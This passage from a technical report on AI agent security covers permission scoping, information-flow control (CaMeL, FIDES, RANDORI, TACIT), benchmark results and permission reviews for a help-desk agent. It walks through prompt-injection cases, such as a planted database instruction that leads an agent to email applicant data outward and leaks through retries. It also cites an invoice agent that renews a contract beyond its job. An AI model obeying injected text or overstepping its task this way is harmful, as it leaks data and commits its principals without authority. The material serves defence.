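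Shi and colleagues reply that the solver detects every loosening, even when an attack has fooled the model that proposed it. In their tests, with every change approved automatically, attacks aimed at the update process succeeded only slightly more often than ordinary attacks. This is a good answer to the worry about silent changes, but a person may still have to decide whether a change is legitimate, and the 93% approval rate suggests many people will approve it.

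Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem in part by having a solver choose the scopes. When they asked language models to choose instead, the models often picked scopes that were too broad. In tasks with several apps, GPT-5's choices allowed 12% more methods on average than MiniScope's, and the small model Qwen3-30B's choices allowed more than twice as many as MiniScope's.

A language model still writes the plan that MiniScope's solver works from. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to reply to an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope correctly works out the smallest set of scopes for sending and deleting. The attack fails only because the user notices the request for permission to delete and refuses it.

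Progent's first policy can also be too broad even without an attack. The solver compares each new policy with the previous one, so it has nothing to compare the first with. If an IT employee tells the agent to "sort out IT-4127", the model may give the agent access to the whole help folder and permission to reply to the customer. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that vague requests can lead to excessive permissions, and they let companies require a person to review the first policy.

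A narrow role limits the damage from such mistakes. If the agent's account can open only the help folder, even the most permissive policy can't give it access to more than that folder's 120 files. The company should therefore keep the narrow account when it adds task-by-task permissions.

### When the task needs both the file and the ticket

Task-by-task permissions can match exactly what a task needs and still allow a leak. Suppose a payments spreadsheet at the invented company stops calculating its totals. A finance employee files an IT ticket and asks the agent to add a comment describing the fault. The agent needs permission only to read that spreadsheet and comment on that ticket.

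With the finance employee's full access and permission to comment on all 300 open tickets, the agent could have copied any of 1,150 files into any ticket, a total of 345,000 combinations. The task's permissions limit it to one spreadsheet and one ticket. However, 60 IT staff can read that ticket, and none of them is allowed to open the spreadsheet.

The agent could write either of these comments:

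- "The formula in row 14 divides by an empty cell."
- "The formula fails in the row for our main supplier, which we haven't paid for three months."

The first is what the employee wanted and the second is a leak. Progent would treat them the same, because both use the same tool on the same ticket and differ only in their text. MiniScope would too, since both need the same scope. Shi et al. and Zhu et al. acknowledge that their systems don't stop misuse within the permissions a task needs. The method in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) has the same limitation. It hides risky tools from an agent until a trusted step, such as the user confirming a recipient, has authorised them.

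A Progent rule could restrict the comment to a list of approved sentences, but IT staff can't write a sentence in advance for every fault in every spreadsheet. Revoking the agent's access to the file before it comments wouldn't help either, because the contents are already in the model's context.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose that a session keep a record of the kinds of access it has had, even after that access ends, so that it can't get around Meta's Rule of Two. But the rule would allow both comments here, because the finance employee wrote the ticket herself and the session has no untrusted input. A ban on all comments outside finance after the agent has read a finance file would block both. Allowing only the first requires checking what the comment reveals from the spreadsheet and who will read the comment.

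## Checking each write against its sources in CaMeL and FIDES

Progent and MiniScope check tool calls, so they couldn't tell the harmless comment about a broken formula from the leak about a late payment. Information-flow control tracks the data instead. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes it as governing how data may influence a computation and reach other parties after a program has gained access to it. The software labels each piece of data with the people who may read it and gives anything made from that data a matching label. It compares the label with the audience before each write. This enforces the reader-set rule for the files an agent used, rather than for every file it could open.

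Both comments draw on the finance spreadsheet, so they get its label and the software blocks them. That stops the leak, but someone in finance has to release the harmless comment. CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, 2025) and FIDES (Microsoft, 2025) work this way.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, extends a design that Simon Willison proposed in 2023, with one model to plan and another to read. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

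1. A planning model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees the contents of a file or ticket.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It tags every value with its sources and its permitted readers.
3. When a step involves understanding text, the interpreter sends the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The answer comes back as another tagged value, which the planning model doesn't see.
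4. Before each tool call, a policy (a small Python function) examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

An instruction hidden in a ticket can reach only the quarantined model, so it can't add a tool call to the plan, but it can still change what that model writes. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the example of an injection in calendar data that alters an email the agent was already going to send.

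Separating the models therefore doesn't prevent leaks by itself. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves this with an agent that handles private notes and an email. Without tags, an injection leads the quarantined model to quote the notes in a reply, which the plan then sends. Adding tags and a policy that checks them blocks the reply, whatever the quarantined model does.

### A refused summary at the invented company

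Suppose a sales employee files ticket IT-4130, asking why a supplier has stopped delivering. A finance employee tells her agent to summarise the supplier's contact page and the payments spreadsheet in a comment on the ticket. All 400 staff can open the contact page, but only the 40 finance staff can open the spreadsheet. CaMeL's plan might look like this:

```
contacts = read_file("Supplier contacts")
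payments = read_file("Supplier payments")
summary  = quarantined_model("Summarise these files", contacts, payments)
add_comment("IT-4130", summary)
```

The interpreter works out who may read the summary:

readers(summary) = readers(contacts) ∩ readers(payments) = the 40 finance staff

| Value | Sources | Permitted readers | Allowed in IT-4130? |
|---|---|---|---|
| contacts | The contact page | 400 staff | Yes |
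| payments | The spreadsheet | 40 finance staff | No |
| summary | Both files | 40 finance staff | No |

None of the ticket's 61 readers works in finance, so the policy denies the last line of the plan. The policy would allow the same comment in a private queue that only finance staff can read. If the finance employee had asked for a summary of only the contact page, the comment would have gone into IT-4130 without anyone's approval, because all 61 readers can open that page.

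The policy would deny the comment even if it didn't mention payments, because every file that went into the quarantined model counts as a source.

Applying the policy also requires identifying which ticket the agent is writing to and who reads it. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that CaMeL and FIDES rely on tools with a clear meaning. A call to add a comment to IT-4130 includes the ticket's ID, but an agent that operates a web page produces only clicks and keystrokes, which are hard to write a policy for.

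### Labels and hidden variables in FIDES

FIDES gives each piece of data a label with two parts. Confidentiality covers who may read the data, and integrity covers whether an attacker could have written it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, combine labels by keeping the more restrictive value of each part:

| | A ticket that all staff can read | A finance file | Text made from both |
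|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted readers | 400 staff | 40 finance staff | 40 finance staff |
| Integrity | Untrusted | Trusted | Untrusted |

An integrity label can also be a set of possible writers, and data combined from several sources gets the union of their sets. The password-reset page's label would then list 400 possible writers, and a policy could keep the page's text out of replies about passwords.

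An ordinary agent puts every file it opens into the model's context, so everything it writes afterwards takes on the labels of all those files. FIDES avoids this by storing restricted or untrusted data in a variable and giving the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can still pass the variable to a tool or have an isolated model summarise its contents.

CaMeL's planner writes its program in advance, while FIDES's planner works step by step and can open a variable when the next step depends on its contents. Opening a variable adds its label to the context, which may block later writes.

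To find out whether a ticket is about a printer, the planner can restrict the isolated model to a yes-or-no answer and then read that answer. The answer is still untrusted, but its label also records that it is a yes-or-no value. A policy can accept it because one bit can't carry an instruction to email a file to a stranger.

FIDES has two basic policies. An agent may take an action with consequences only if trusted data led to it, and it may send data out only if every recipient is permitted to read that data. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* shows how the second policy prevents an accidental leak. Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has asked about them. A reply based on both emails has the reader label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to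 Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the reply's label would include him and the agent could send it.

Microsoft's sample policy for posting in a Teams channel allows a message if either the context is trusted or every member may read the content. Costa and colleagues reason that when the context contains no untrusted data, a disclosure can be assumed to be intentional. That assumption fails for the CFO's agent, which revealed salaries because of an ordinary question. If the system had labelled the question and the spreadsheets as trusted, the sample policy would have allowed the disclosure. The invented company should therefore require the reader check for every write, whether or not the context is trusted.

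### Releasing a redacted summary

The sales employee still needs an answer. Finance could tell her that it is in contact with the supplier and expects deliveries to resume next week. This answer leaves out the missed payments, but if the agent drafts it from the spreadsheet, only the 40 finance staff may read it until someone authorised releases it. Security researchers call this release declassification.

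That person should be one of the 40. Software often sends an approval request to whoever is using the agent, which works here because she is in finance. If an IT employee were using an agent with access to finance files, the draft in the request could show him information he isn't allowed to see. The company would have to send the request to finance instead, and finance would have to decide which of its staff may release information.

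The approval should cover one text and one ticket. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, considered letting their agent ask for a less restrictive confidentiality label on data. They had it ask about each call instead, because whether a disclosure is appropriate often depends on the situation. The spreadsheet would therefore keep its label, and the next summary would need its own approval.

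If an email contains a to-do list with ten tasks, the user can mark the email as trusted once instead of approving ten actions. This changes the email's integrity label but not who may read it.

The request should also show who would gain access. Microsoft's sample policy lists the channel members who aren't permitted readers. For IT-4130, the list would contain all 61 people, which might lead a finance employee to reread the wording.

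*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system in which the agent never has permission to release classified data. TACIT keeps the data in a container. The agent's code can compare or summarise what is inside, but opening the container requires a separate permission, which a suitably cleared person could hold. A compiler checks the code before it runs and rejects any attempt to bypass this restriction.

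Some releases don't need a person's approval each time. When an employee asks whether finance has paid her expense claim, a FIDES policy could allow a yes-or-no answer from the finance file into her ticket. But the policy has to specify the question as well as the type of answer, because a policy that allowed any yes-or-no answer would also allow the answer to "Is the company behind on its payments?"

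### What the checks cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the average share of tasks completed across AgentDojo's four areas when there was no attack, and the number of injections that succeeded in separate tests. The injection counts exclude cases that the researchers found AgentDojo had scored incorrectly.

| Agent | Policies enforced | Tasks completed | Successful injections |
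|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 84% | 152 |
| Ordinary, with labels | Yes | 42% | 0 |
| FIDES | No | 61% | 21 |
| FIDES | Yes | 50% | 0 |

Policies stopped the attacks on both the ordinary agent and FIDES, but hidden variables let FIDES complete more tasks with policies on. The difference was largest in the Slack tasks, where FIDES with policies completed 48% and the ordinary agent completed 20%, down from 93% without policies. With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES's average lead over the ordinary agent with policies grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

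CaMeL has a similar drawback. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks and compared it with their own agent, RANDORI, which always enforces its policies.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL with policies | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
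| RANDORI | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| CaMeL without policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| RANDORI | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks and stopped all 629 attacks on the full AgentDojo benchmark. SecureClaw, a rival defence, completed 59 tasks but didn't stop every attack. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens of an unprotected GPT-4o agent on the median task. FIDES's calls to its isolated model also add delay and tokens, and Costa and colleagues hadn't yet tried to make FIDES efficient.

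Some of the lost tasks are ones a company would want the agent to refuse. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which would let an attacker who can edit the file direct the agent. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that separating planning from reading can't support tasks whose steps are written in untrusted data. A help desk has such a task whenever a ticket lists steps to follow.

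Kolluri and colleagues also object to comparing these agents with unprotected ones, because real products often require a person to approve any action with consequences. An agent with labels needs approval only when an action fails a policy. On AgentDojo, basic information-flow control reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed. Their agent, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES and gives the planner the labels and policies, so the planner can choose steps the policies allow. Without human help, PRUDENTIA completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES, and it reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

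Stopping injections may be a weaker reason to accept this drawback if a company uses a strong recent model. In tests reported in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), none of 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded without CaMeL, and 1.5% succeeded on Claude Fable 5. The researchers warn that stronger attacks might do better. For a shared drive, the better reason to check each write is that models also leak information without an attacker, as GPT-5.5 did in the *MuPPET* group chats.

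### Successors that keep more of the agent's work

RANDORI completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with policies, though it enforced only some of CaMeL's policies. It first tests its plan on an artificial copy of the bank account, where it can fix errors without access to real data. The planner may also mark particular untrusted data as trusted, but it must decide this before it is exposed to outside data.

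The second feature, permission to mark data as trusted, explains both successful attacks. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill by following instructions in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the text. Without this permission, RANDORI blocked the attack but completed only 26 of 48 tasks with MiMo-v2.5, instead of 31. Garby and colleagues proved that marking data as trusted can't create a way to leak secrets, because the label's two parts, trust and secrecy, stay separate.

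TACIT may have the strongest results of the three. Odersky and colleagues found no significant loss in task performance, and Garby and colleagues reported that it resisted all but one of 1,926 attacks across AgentDojo's four areas. In that one case, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo counted the quotation as a successful attack.

Labels also have to stay attached to data when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues protected three agents with CaMeL and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction planted in the database led the last agent, which sends messages, to email the applicants' data to an outsider as well. The other agents had treated the database text as data, but this agent received it as part of its request, so its planner followed the instruction.

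The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends the request and the data separately and keeps the tags on the data. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, CaMeL on each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, or 13.4 for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. These tests had no policies on data, so they don't measure how well multi-CaMeL enforces reader sets or how many more tasks would go uncompleted as a result.

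### What companies can use now

Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that reads a public bug report containing an injected instruction, then a private file of secrets. When the agent tries to post the secrets as a comment, the policy blocks the call or asks a person, because the context contains private data and the comment would be public. Microsoft has also added experimental FIDES support to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, and worked with GitHub to add labels to its MCP connector.

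Agent Framework's confidentiality labels are too coarse for the invented company. The three levels are public, private and "user identity", which is for personal data. Finance and HR files would both be private, so a policy that allowed private data into the finance queue would also allow HR files. Microsoft's open-source gateway for MCP connectors supports lists of named readers, which the company needs, but someone would have to write a function that turns each file's access list into a label and a policy that looks up who can read each ticket.

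CaMeL checks its policies as the plan runs, so an agent can do a lot of work before the final write fails. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks the plan before any tool runs and returns any plan that breaks a rule to the planner for repair. It can also enforce rules about a whole task, such as requiring the agent to resolve or escalate every open incident ticket before it finishes. But checks that depend on who may read a value still have to wait until the plan runs.

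### When the drive's permissions are wrong or missing

A label repeats any mistake in the file's permissions, so it wouldn't protect a salary file that someone had accidentally shared with all staff.

Missing labels can be worse. Agent Framework treats the output of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so if a developer forgot to label the drive connector, the agent could post content from all 1,200 files anywhere. Microsoft is asking users whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. That would help against injections, but the agent could still leak the files if their content counted as public. The company running the agent should treat an unlabelled file as having no permitted readers. The agent then can't use the file in a reply until someone fixes the label, which is inconvenient but helps people notice the mistake.

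Some data has no access list to copy. Costa and colleagues inferred an email's readers from its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared the email more widely. In that case the label lists too few people, which is safe, but the agent may refuse to tell someone what they already know.

### When labels leave nobody who may read the reply

In the IT-4130 example, the agent summarised the two files without reading the ticket. If the plan had also given the ticket's text to the quarantined model, the summary's permitted readers would have been only the people who can read all three. No one in finance can read the ticket, so the summary would have had no permitted readers, and the agent couldn't have posted it even in the finance queue.

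The same thing happens gradually in a long session, because under Agent Framework's rules a restrictive label stays in the context for the rest of the run. An agent that handled the day's tickets in one session might open a finance file at nine o'clock and be unable to answer an ordinary IT ticket at ten, even if the answer came from an unrestricted file.

The company can start a new session for each ticket, which also stops one employee's ticket from influencing the answer to another's. Within a session, hidden variables keep a restricted file from affecting replies that don't use it. Costa and colleagues also describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies which parts of the context influenced a response and regenerates the response from those parts alone. If a reply about printers didn't need the finance file, the new version can be shown to all 400 people who are allowed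 to read the printer article.

### Leaks through what the agent does

Checking the labels on text doesn't stop the implicit flows that Denning described. In the laptop example, the agent could reveal the resignation just by closing the request to renew the lease.

This gap in FIDES is deliberate. Its guarantee covers data that the agent copies or transforms, but Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who sees which tools the agent calls may learn something from its decisions. A stricter guarantee would effectively ban every public action after the agent had read anything secret. A help-desk agent, for example, could not close a ticket after reading an unrelated HR file.

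CaMeL blocks an email if the plan's decision to send it depends on a secret. But Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can miss information revealed by a skipped step, and that repeated attempts after a refusal can leak a secret one bit at a time. Their own programming language tracks such decisions and retries and has a machine-checked proof, though an observer may still learn something from whether a program finishes.

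For the invented company, the simplest protection is to keep the ticket agent from reading HR files when it decides what to do with IT tickets. If the agent has to use those files, the policy for closing or reassigning a ticket should check the labels of the data that influenced the decision, as the policy for comments would. The company should also limit how many times the agent can retry after a refusal.

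### When more people can read the ticket later

Checking each write doesn't solve the problem of people who gain access later. Suppose the finance agent posts a summary of the payments spreadsheet in the private finance queue, whose 40 readers are all allowed to see it. A week later, a finance employee adds an IT technician to the ticket to fix a formula. The technician can now read the summary, and no policy has run, because the agent didn't write anything.

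The company could treat a new reader as a new write of everything already on the ticket. If the agent's comments are c₁ to cₙ, a person p may join only if:

p ∈ readers(c₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(cₙ)

Here readers(c) means the people a comment's label allows to read it. If the agent has used only open files on a ticket, any of the 400 staff could join the ticket, but an outside contractor couldn't. On the finance ticket, the technician would fail the test. Finance could then release the summary to him, hide it, or open a separate ticket for the formula. The same test should run when someone moves a ticket to another queue or makes an internal note public.

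This requires the ticketing tool to store a label with each of the agent's comments and check it before giving anyone new access to the ticket. A check in the agent's software isn't enough, because employees add people and move tickets without the agent. Comments that employees write have no label. If the company labeled each one with the people who could read the ticket when it was written, nobody new could join any ticket without a release, so the company would probably have to leave those comments out of the check.

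File permissions can also change after a write. Suppose the payments spreadsheet was open to all staff by mistake when the agent summarised it in a comment on an IT ticket, and finance restricts it the next day. The comment's stored label still lists 400 readers. If the company also keeps the comment's sources, as CaMeL's tags do, it can recalculate the label, find every comment based on the spreadsheet and remove those that no longer pass the check. The company can't undo the fact that people may have read them, but it would know which tickets to check and whom to ask.

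## Permission reviews in the 2026 guidance for agents

File permissions, ticket audiences and connectors change after a company launches an agent, so access that was safe at launch may become dangerous within months. In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States warned about this in joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*.

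In one of the guidance's scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses and inherits the agent's access, which is enough to change contracts and approve payments. Nobody notices at first, because in the logs the activity looks like a trusted agent's normal work.

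The attacker got in through the tool, but the damage depended on what the agent was allowed to do. If the agent had only ever read contracts, a review a few months after launch could have led the organisation to remove the agent's permission to change them.

In a second scenario, an organisation adds an outside scheduling component to an agent that sorts customer support tickets. It doesn't properly review the component's privileges and grants broad access at start-up. When an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on authorisation decisions it stored earlier. This lets the attacker use account-management functions that should need a fresh check each time, and then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

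### What the agencies recommend

The agencies advise organisations to keep a registry of agents and the roles each one may have, periodically compare it with the agents that are actually running, and deny access to any agent that isn't listed. At the invented company, the ticket agent's owner might not know about the digest agent that sends ticket replies to a repair firm, and this comparison could reveal it.

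The guidance also recommends separate roles for agents that coordinate, agents that read and agents that act, and an expiry date on any access one agent delegates to another. High-risk agents should run in their own isolated domains. No agent should have write access to logs or be able to change its own privileges.

A central policy service should authorise each request as it arrives. This would have stopped the attacker in the ticket scenario from relying on old decisions. It might not have helped with the procurement agent, because its excessive permissions were still in force and a request to approve a payment could have passed a fresh check. A permission review corrects excessive permissions that these checks would otherwise enforce.

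The agencies recommend logging every change to an agent's identity or privileges and auditing regularly for drift, which is a growing difference between the access the company intended and the access the agent has. They don't say how often to audit. If unwanted permissions appear at random times, each one lasts half the review interval on average until a review finds it. That is six months with yearly reviews and six weeks with quarterly ones.

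### Low-risk tasks only

The agencies' most restrictive advice is to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". A ticket agent that answers printer questions from 120 help articles would probably qualify. The separate finance and HR agents described earlier would not, even if the company divided their audiences carefully.

Many companies already go further. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy percent said they let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. About three in ten organisations would let an agent change a live production system or run a security investigation with nobody checking its work. The survey's sponsor is unclear, but a vice president of Illumio, which sells segmentation software, interprets the results in the article.

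The guidance allows some more ambitious uses. It recommends deploying agents in phases with gradually increasing access, and it describes how people should approve high-stakes actions. A company could reasonably start with the help folder and review any extension to finance or HR files as a new deployment.

### OpenAI's advice on combinations and updates

OpenAI's August guide, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), explains what such a review should cover. Searching tickets, changing records and sending messages outside the company carry different risks, so approving a connector to a familiar service shouldn't mean approving everything it can do. OpenAI advises companies to keep an inventory that records each capability's owner, its expected effect and the agents that may use it.

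Companies should review each capability alone and in combination with others. OpenAI recommends testing combinations, such as access to sensitive data and the ability to send it outside the company, as a standard part of security testing.

An update may also add a write action to a connector that was approved when it could only read data. OpenAI advises blocking the new action until its owner has reviewed it. To follow this advice, the invented company would have to change the default setting in Atlassian's connector, which allows new write permissions automatically.

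OpenAI suggests identifying the most serious action an agent can complete before someone else has to make a decision. In its example, an agent summarises customer cases and drafts replies, and a person approves each reply before it goes out. That approval covers only the replies, so the permission reviewer also has to consider what the agent reads.

An agent's permissions can allow an action that falls outside its job. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. A reviewer might find the supplier and the amount within the agent's limits, but renewing would commit the company to a contract. The inventory should therefore state the agent's task, in this case processing approved invoices.

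### What NIST's existing controls require

Several security controls in SP 800-53, a catalogue published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), already apply to agents. For example, the least-privilege control covers users and "processes acting on behalf of users", as STIG Viewer's *Least Privilege* shows.

| Control | What it covers | A question it raises about the ticket agent |
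|---|---|---|
| AC-2, account management | Creating, reviewing and removing accounts | Does the agent's account still have an owner? |
| AC-4, information flow enforcement | Where information may go | May everyone who reads this ticket open the file? |
| AC-5, separation of duties | Dividing work to prevent misuse of privileges | Should one agent read finance files and answer IT tickets? |
| AC-6, least privilege | Allowing only the access a task needs | Does the agent need more than the help folder? |
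| AC-6(7), review of user privileges | Checking whether the need still exists | Does the agent still have to close tickets? |

AC-4 is the closest to the reader-set rule. AC-5 is useful for finding combinations of permissions that aren't visible in any single product. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, violations of separation of duties can span several systems, so organisations should consider all those systems together. For the ticket agent, that means one person reviews the drive and the ticketing tool together.

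Under AC-6(7), organisations review privileges at an interval they choose. If they can't confirm that a privilege is still needed, they must take corrective action, according to STIG Viewer's *Review of User Privileges*. Whoever wants to keep a permission therefore has to show that it is still needed.

An organisation might not apply all of these controls to a help desk. The U.S. Department of Education (2025) lists account management for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, but lists information flow enforcement, separation of duties and least privilege only for moderate- and high-impact systems. If a company rates its ticketing tool as low-impact because most tickets are about printers, it may skip controls it will need once an agent connects the tool to a shared drive.

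NIST is developing overlays that adapt its SP 800-53 control catalogue to particular kinds of AI system, but those for agents are still far from finished. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still lists single-agent and multi-agent systems as proposed use cases, and its newest draft is a January outline for predictive AI, such as software that forecasts when a machine will fail. NIST renamed the project on October 20, 2026, to follow an executive order directing federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence".

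In that outline, NIST (2026) plans to release the agent volume last. It intended to publish the first two volumes as drafts by the 2026 fiscal year's third quarter, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. Organisations won't have to use the overlays. In the meantime, a company can apply the existing controls to its agents.

### What Microsoft Entra can review

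Microsoft Entra, which manages identities and sign-ins, has a built-in tool for access reviews. A reviewer gets a list of the accounts that have access to a resource and approves or denies each one. Microsoft lists the usual targets as groups, applications, administrative roles, and bundles of access called access packages.

| What the company wants to check | Whether Entra can help |
|---|---|
| Who belongs to a group | Yes |
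| Who may use an application | Yes, if the application requires users to be assigned to it |
| Which administrative roles an agent's account has | Yes |
| Which files someone has shared directly in SharePoint | No |
| Who has access in an application not connected to Entra | Only if the company uploads the data |
| Whether a ticket's readers may open the file behind a reply | No |

Entra uses the date an account last signed in or used an application to make recommendations to reviewers. That helps find former employees' accounts, but an agent that answers tickets every day will always look active, even if it has never used half its permissions. In one of Microsoft's sample plans, the system automatically removes any account that hasn't signed in interactively for 90 days. An agent may never sign in that way, so the same rule could remove a busy agent.

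Microsoft recommends giving agents access through packages that expire. Each agent can have a sponsor, a person accountable for its access, who receives a notice before the expiry date. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses the access. This default is safer than letting the agent keep it, because forgotten permissions end without anyone having to find them. Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments* warns that permissions assigned directly to an agent don't expire this way.

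An agent's package can include groups, directory roles and API permissions, but not SharePoint site roles. If a company used a package to give an agent the Sites.Selected scope so that it could read help articles in SharePoint, the package would show that the agent may open selected sites, but not which ones. The package would look the same if an administrator later granted the agent access to the HR site, so the reviewer would also have to check the grants in SharePoint.

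In May 2026, a Microsoft employee said that companies still had to review agents periodically and manually (Microsoft, 2026). Daily.Entra.News' *Agent Default Inactivity Policy*, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, has since listed preview features for periodically reconfirming that agents are needed. A separate preview policy notifies owners after 60 days of inactivity, disables the agent's identity after 90 and deletes it after 455. New reports can show where an agent's direct access doesn't match its packages, which could help find an agent that someone had added to the all-staff group by hand.

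### Searching for dangerous combinations

Access reviews usually examine one permission at a time. Invariant Labs (2025), a research division of the security company Snyk, introduced toxic flow analysis in July 2025 to find sequences of tools that are dangerous together. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* notes that every tool in such a sequence may be doing exactly what its developer intended.

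Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes software that first draws a graph of the orders in which an agent could use its tools. This graph links tools, unlike the influence graph described earlier, which links agents. The software labels each tool by how far the company can trust its content, how sensitive its data is and whether it can send data out. It then finds and scores the sequences that would cause a security violation, such as reading a stranger's ticket, opening a private file and requesting a web page.

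The search can only find combinations of the tools it covers. Snyk's scanner originally covered only connectors that users had installed, so it would have missed the 2025 attack on Cursor through a Jira ticket, which also used tools built into Cursor. Snyk Labs then added an option to include built-in tools.

The labels also leave out details that matter for shared drives and ticketing tools. The current scanner, Snyk's *Agent Scan*, reads an agent's configuration files and collects descriptions of its tools. A description can show that a tool reads files, but not whether the agent's account can open 120 of them or 1,200. It can show that a tool posts comments, but not whether they go to a private finance queue or a stranger's ticket. The company has to add the access lists and who can read each ticket itself.

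Toxic flow analysis covers only flows that begin with content from an attacker, so it misses the CFO's agent, which leaked salaries after an honest question. To find accidental leaks, the company can drop that condition and look for any file whose contents could reach someone not allowed to open it. In *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025), the consultancy Thoughtworks called the technique promising but still at an early stage.

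### A review of the ticket agent

Suppose the invented company launched its ticket agent in December with access to the 120 help articles in Google Drive. In Jira, the agent comments on employees' tickets and writes internal notes on customers' tickets. The company first reviews the agent's permissions in July. The reviewer lists every permission the agent has, including any that came through a group or a software update, and compares the list with 90 days of logs.

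| Permission | When and why the agent got it | Use in the past 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Read the 120 help articles | At launch, to answer tickets | 96 articles |
| Read the 780 other open files | In March, when an administrator added its account to the all-staff group | 14 files |
| Read and comment on employees' tickets | At launch, to answer them | Daily |
| Read customers' tickets and write internal notes | At launch, to draft replies | Daily |
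| Change the status of employees' tickets | In January, to close 300 abandoned tickets | None |
| Open web pages | In May, through an update to the agent's software | 31 times |

The logs alone don't show which files the agent needs. The agent hasn't opened 24 of the help articles, but some may cover problems that occur once a year, and every employee can read them anyway. It opened 14 files outside the help folder. The reviewer finds that two of these helped answer questions about office hours, while the other 12 only turned up in searches. The company can copy the two useful files into the help folder and remove the agent from the all-staff group.

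The reviewer then checks who can read what the agent writes. The table shows how many files the agent can open in July (900) and the result of applying the reader-set rule.

| Where data can go | Readers the company expected | Readers in July | Files whose content may go there |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comment on an employee's ticket | 60 IT staff and the employee | Those 61 people and the repair firm | 30 |
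| An internal note on a customer's ticket | 60 IT staff | 60 IT staff | 900 |
| A web address the agent opens | None | Anyone who runs a website | 30 |

The repair firm appears in the first row because of the digest agent. The ticket agent's own permissions don't show this, so the reviewer has to check in Jira which people and agents can read the queue, then find out where those agents write.

### Choosing which permissions to remove

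The reviewer looks for combinations by counting the paths by which an attacker's text could cause private data to leave the company. The agent has three sources of untrusted text: employees' tickets, customers' tickets and web pages. It can read three kinds of private data: the 90 unpublished help articles, the 780 other open files and the tickets themselves. Data can leave in two ways, through web requests and the digest. If the agent can use all of these in one session, there are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 paths.

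| Change | Untrusted sources × private data × ways out | Paths left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 3 × 2 | 18 |
| Remove the agent from the all-staff group | 3 × 2 × 2 | 12 |
| Block the digest agent from reading the replies | 3 × 3 × 1 | 9 |
| Remove the web tool | 2 × 3 × 1 | 6 |
| Remove the web tool and block the digest agent | 2 × 3 × 0 | 0 |

Removing the web tool would help more than removing any other single permission, because the tool both brings in untrusted text and sends data out. The agent uses this tool, so a review that removed only unused permissions would have kept it. The company should find another way to do that work, such as a separate agent with no access to the drive.

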